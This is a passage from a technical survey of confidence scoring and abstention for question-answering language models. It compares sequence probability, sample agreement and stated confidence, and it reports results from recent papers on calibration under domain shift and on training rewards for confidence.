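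Ye and Durrett compared the same options with 500 examples. The table gives coverage-F1 AUC, where higher is better, with the estimated ranking error in brackets.

| Test data | MaxProb, original reader | LIME calibrator | MaxProb, fine-tuned reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent, modified passages | 70.9 (0.89) | 83.9 (0.39) | 92.7 (0.42) |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 (0.51) | 78.7 (0.44) | 77.6 (0.52) |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 (0.66) | 78.2 (0.56) | 82.5 (0.52) |

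Fine-tuning was clearly better on AddSent and HotpotQA, and the calibrator was slightly better on TriviaQA. On AddSent, fine-tuning repaired the ranking about as well as the calibrator and also corrected many of the answers. But the reader fine-tuned on AddSent had learned a narrow pattern, and its AUC on HotpotQA was 65.8, 10 points below the original reader's. Only the calibrator can be used when the developer cannot change the model's weights, although LIME's 2,048 runs per question are expensive if the provider charges for each.

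Setting the threshold also requires labels. These papers measure coverage at 80% accuracy by using the test answers to find the best cut-off, which a deployed system cannot do. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) compared two ways of using labels for models that answer questions about medical images, leaving the answering model unchanged. The first used all the labels to set a threshold. The second used half to retrain a probe, a small model that estimates confidence from the answering model's internal states, and half to set the probe's threshold. A threshold counted as certified if a statistical bound put the error rate among accepted answers below 20%.

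With 1,000 labelled questions from the SLAKE dataset, retraining the probe raised certified coverage from 6.8% to 37.6%, pooled over five models. But for one strong model with 500 labels, using the labels only to set a threshold for the existing probe certified 48.7% of the answers. Splitting them between retraining and setting the threshold certified only 5.1%, because too few remained to establish the error rate. Retraining therefore helps when the existing score ranks badly and labels are plentiful.

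Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried choosing the threshold that met the 20% limit on the labelled questions, without a statistical bound. These thresholds exceeded the limit on new questions in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 for certified thresholds. The certificate is only valid if future questions resemble the labelled ones, so a further change of domain would require new labels.

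## Confidence scores of language models that generate the answer

Many question-answering systems now give the passage to a language model that writes the answer one token at a time. Such a model can rephrase the passage, write out its reasoning, or name something the passage never mentions. These models have no single equivalent of MaxProb. As a confidence score, developers can use the probability of the words in the answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or a number the model writes when asked how confident it is.

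### How a sequence probability is formed

At each step, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. Let $x$ be the question with its passage, and let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the tokens of the answer, including the marker that ends it. The probability of the whole answer is the product

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}) .$$

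When a language model generates the answer, softmax normalises over possible next tokens instead of positions in the passage. The vocabulary is the same size for every question, so a longer passage does not automatically add candidates. Adding the same constant to every logit at a given step still leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Each extra token multiplies the product of token probabilities by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. The usual correction is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, $P(a \mid x)^{1/n}$. This can favour long answers instead, because easily predicted tokens pull the mean towards 1. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.3 to a one-token name and probability 1 to the end marker. The geometric mean is 0.55. If the same name appears in a 20-token output whose other tokens all have probability 1, the mean is 0.94.

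The wording of an answer also affects its confidence score. In this invented example, the model can word its answer to the Super Bowl question in two ways, and each word counts as one token. The last number in each list is for the end marker.

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Levi's Stadium" | 0.50, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| "At Levi's Stadium" | 0.45, 0.98, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
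| A wrong answer to another question | 0.60, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The shorter wording scores higher under the product, and the longer one scores higher under the geometric mean. Both measures rank the wrong answer first, although the two correct wordings have a combined probability of 0.88. The probability splits between wordings much as a span reader's probability splits between repeated mentions, but nobody can list every possible wording. Rabanser and Papernot note that researchers have not agreed on how to turn sequence probabilities into scores for deciding when to abstain, and that small changes to the prompt or the decoding settings can outweigh the effects under study.

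Reasoning adds another complication. Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the probability of a final answer depends heavily on the reasoning written before it. If $r$ is a reasoning text, the model's overall probability of answer $a$ is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r) .$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to one stadium half the time and to another the other half, and the model then names the stadium its reasoning reached with probability 0.99. The answer tokens score 0.99 whichever stadium the model names, but the overall probability of each stadium is about 0.5.

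### Agreement among samples and confidence stated in words

Sampling several complete responses estimates that overall probability. If seven of ten samples name Levi's Stadium in any wording, the agreement for Levi's Stadium is 0.7. A program or a second model has to group the answers that mean the same thing.

Semantic entropy summarises the same groups in one number for the whole question. It is $-\sum_m p_m \log p_m$, where $p_m$ is the share of samples in group $m$, and equals 0.61 in this example. A low value means high confidence. Every answer to the question gets the same score, including those in the group of three.

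Sampling removes the dependence on wording, but a model can repeat the same mistake in every sample. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers to TriviaQA questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so the score could not rank them against each other. A small classifier trained on the model's internal states gave these tied answers different scores, and its AUROC was 0.888, compared with 0.844 for semantic entropy. For Llama-3.2-3B, semantic entropy did better, with an AUROC of 0.884 compared with 0.813 for the classifier. Combining the two scores generally helped.

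Asking a language model to state its confidence requires only one response and no access to its probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, and the number can change with the wording of the answer. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a Llama model trained to state its confidence gave different numbers for answers with the same meaning.

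*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compares all three kinds of score on nine reasoning models, using mathematics problems and factual questions. The figures are averages over 36 model-dataset combinations.

| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean over the whole response | 0.655 |
| Geometric mean over the answer tokens | 0.622 |
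| Stated confidence | 0.635 |
| Agreement with 100 sampled responses | 0.836 |

Agreement ranked answers far better but took about a hundred times as much compute. Zollo and colleagues also trained a small model to predict agreement from a single response, and it reached an AUROC of 0.708 when trained on five responses per question. Under distribution shift, they measured calibration but not AUROC.

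### Extracting names from filings, news and tweets

Zheng and colleagues measured ranking under shift and found that the AUROC of their BERT model fell from 0.92 on company filings to just over 0.6 on financial news and tweets. They also trained a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to write a structured list of the names in a sentence, with a type for each.

Sequence probability was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole list, and span probability was the same mean over the tokens of one name. Agreement was the share of five sampled lists that contained the name with the same type. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

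| Confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Span probability | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Agreement | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

Sequence probability was best on filings and worst on the other two, probably because of the dilution illustrated by the 20-token output above. Most tokens in the list are brackets, quotation marks and labels, which the model predicts almost perfectly in any domain. Span probability leaves these tokens out. On tweets, the average sequence probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong predictions.

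The advantage of span probability may not hold for larger models. In a single training run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, span and sequence probability scored almost the same on tweets (0.638 and 0.637), and agreement scored higher, at 0.663.

The extracted names were often wrong even when AUROC was high. On tweets, only 30.8% of the names that the 0.5B model extracted were correct. Keeping the 60% with the highest span probability raised this to 42.7%.

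Zheng and colleagues tested abstaining on whole sentences. They gave each sentence the lowest confidence of any name extracted from it and counted the sentence as wrong if it contained any error. On filings, answering only the most confident 40% of sentences cut the error rate from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to roughly 15–25% when the model answered only a small share of sentences. The method failed on tweets, where about 95% of sentences contained an error and none of the confidence scores could be used to select a usefully large set of correct ones.

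With so many errors, even a perfect ranking could reach 80% accuracy on only about 6% of the tweets. The confidence scores also ranked the tweets poorly, with a risk-coverage AUC between 0.92 and 0.95, compared with about 0.80 for a perfect ranking and 0.95 for a random one. One reason may be that names the model misses have no confidence score, so a sentence can score high when the model extracts only the easy names.

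When agreement was used as the confidence score, names in the highest confidence group were correct less often than those in the group just below, on both news and tweets. The model labelled prominent capitalised words as people or organisations in all five samples, so its agreement reflected a stable bias.

A generative model can also produce names that do not occur in the sentence, which a span reader cannot do. Such names accounted for 4–8% of the 0.5B model's predictions. On tweets, 67% of them fell in the lowest third of predictions by span probability, so a threshold would remove many. On news, only 39% did, which is little better than chance.

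### Training stated confidence for coverage

Models can also be trained to report confidence scores. Commonly, the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives a reward of $1-(y-c)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being correct is $\eta$, the expected reward is highest at $c = \eta$, so perfect training would also produce the best possible ranking. In practice, Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that models trained this way use only a few round numbers as confidence scores and do not separate their most confident answers well.

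Their alternative, CARE, rewards each confidence by comparing it with the confidences of other answers:

1. The model answers a batch of questions 32 times each and states a confidence every time. For HotpotQA, this gives a pool of 512 answers.
2. For each of seven error limits between 0% and 25%, a program finds the threshold $\tau$ that accepts the most answers from the pool within that limit.
3. A correct answer earns $(c-\tau)^2$ if its confidence is above the threshold and loses that amount if it is below. For a wrong answer, the signs are reversed.

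With a threshold of 0.5, a correct answer with confidence 0.7 earns 0.04 and a correct answer with confidence 0.3 loses 0.04. Two other rewards encourage the model to use many different confidence scores, because tied scores limit which coverage levels a threshold can produce. If every answer has the same score, any threshold accepts all the answers or none.

Real models come close to this extreme. A Qwen2.5-7B model, trained only to answer mathematics problems correctly, wrote just four different confidence scores on one test set. Every threshold gave an error rate between 33.8% and 35.7%, so coverage was zero at every error limit up to 30%.

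Rodriguez and Rohrbach also trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA. They tested it on HotpotQA with distractor paragraphs and on six other datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and factual questions.

| Training reward | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA coverage at 5% risk | Other datasets, AUROC | Other datasets, coverage at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.500 | 0% | 0.501 | 0% |
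| Correct answers and squared error | 0.788 | 34.7% | 0.677 | 12.3% |
| CARE | 0.807 | 74.7% | 0.714 | 23.6% |

CARE more than doubled coverage on HotpotQA at 5% risk, but AUROC rose by only 0.019. Much of the coverage gain came from the top of the ranking, where ties had left few usable thresholds. At 10% risk, the difference in coverage was much smaller (93.5% against 87.5%).

Ranking still weakened on the other datasets. Given CARE's average accuracy of 58.0% there, a perfect ranking would have allowed about 61% coverage at 5% risk, compared with the actual 23.6%. These averages also do not show whether one threshold would work on a mixture of datasets, because each dataset had its own threshold, chosen using the test answers. In the study of Stable LM 2 12B described earlier, scores that ranked answers better within every task sometimes ranked a mixture of tasks worse.

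The benefit under shift was less consistent for Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller model. After training on HotpotQA, its coverage of the other datasets at 5% risk was lower with CARE (5.0%) than with the squared-error reward (7.8%). At 10% risk, its coverage was higher with CARE (18.5% against 14.1%).

More varied scores do not guarantee better ranking either. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a method that directly optimizes the risk-coverage AUC. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach adapted its reward to their HotpotQA experiment, coverage at 5% risk was zero on HotpotQA and 14.5% on the other datasets. In their mathematics experiment, removing CARE's reward for unique numbers lowered coverage at 5% risk from 42.4% to 30.2% in domain but raised it from 15.9% to 18.5% out of domain.

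### Training wrong answers to disagree

Yu and colleagues trained the model to make agreement among its sampled answers a better sign of correctness, instead of training it to state its confidence as a number. Ordinary training for correct answers gives every wrong answer the same reward, so a model can learn to repeat one mistake. Their method adds a reward based on the share $\hat{p}$ of the other samples that agree with an answer. This extra reward is $\hat{p}$ for a correct answer and $1-\hat{p}$ for a wrong one, so a wrong answer earns less when more samples repeat it.

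Suppose three of eight samples give the correct answer, four share one wrong answer, and the last gives a different wrong answer. The extra reward is 0.29 for each correct answer, 0.57 for each of the four matching wrong answers, and 1 for the last. On its own, this reward would therefore favour scattered mistakes over correct answers. Yu and colleagues combine it with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. When they trained a Llama model without the correctness reward, accuracy fell to about 3%.

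In the main tests, the models answered from memory, without a passage. They were trained on HotpotQA and tested on it and three other datasets. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the new reward raised average AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 over the original models. Training only for correct answers changed it by at most 0.02.

However, the definition of a correct result favours agreement. In the AUROC calculation for these models, a question counts as correct if at least half of 16 samples are right. When no answer reaches half of the samples, the question counts as wrong and also tends to get a low confidence. This makes the figures hard to compare with those for stated confidence, which Yu and colleagues judged on a single answer per question.

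### Tests with distracting passages

A smaller experiment by Yu and colleagues resembles the tests of span readers more closely. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the relevant paragraphs and distractors, trained it on HotpotQA, and tested it on two other datasets whose questions require combining facts. The table gives the AUROC of agreement among samples.

| Training reward | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
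|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.759 | 0.704 | 0.677 |
| Correct answers only | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.750 |
| Correct answers and agreement | 0.781 | 0.827 | 0.760 |

The trained models' confidence scores still ranked answers well on the new datasets, and better on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA, even though accuracy was much lower. With the agreement reward, accuracy was 77% on HotpotQA, 42% on MuSiQue and 59% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Most of the gain in ranking came from learning to answer correctly, since the agreement reward added at most 0.014.

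But the shift was mild. All three datasets contain similar kinds of questions, and the training data included distractor paragraphs. Unlike the distractors in AddSent, those paragraphs were not written to resemble the question. The experiment also did not apply a single threshold to a mix of datasets.

Other results suggest distractors can still damage the ranking, as they did in Liu and colleagues' tests of stated confidence, described earlier. In *URAG* (2026), adding ten random documents to the ten retrieved ones reduced both accuracy and certainty on two of three tasks. Certainty should fall when accuracy falls, so we cannot tell from this result whether the ranking became worse.

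*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) describes an error similar to those on AddSent. Gemma2-9B answered with the wrong magazine after reading passages that shared many words with the question but were not about the right magazine. A separate model, trained to predict how useful each passage is, gave these passages high scores, wrongly indicating that the answer was correct. This is only one example, and the scores did not come from Gemma's own probabilities.

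*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.81 for sequence probability in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions had answers in a passage, but the models answered from memory for this measurement, so it did not test reading. Temperature scaling did not reliably improve the ranking. A temperature of 0.5 improved it in none of the five combinations of model and document collection, and temperatures of 2 and 5 improved it in only a minority.

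Researchers already use SQuAD to test generative models' confidence. For example, *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models* (2025) includes Llama-3-8B. To compare such a model directly with the span readers, researchers could give it the same SQuAD questions, with and without AddSent's extra sentences, mixed with questions from other domains. They would need to score one displayed answer per question in all three ways and accept different wordings of the correct answer, because differences in marking could otherwise look like differences in ranking.
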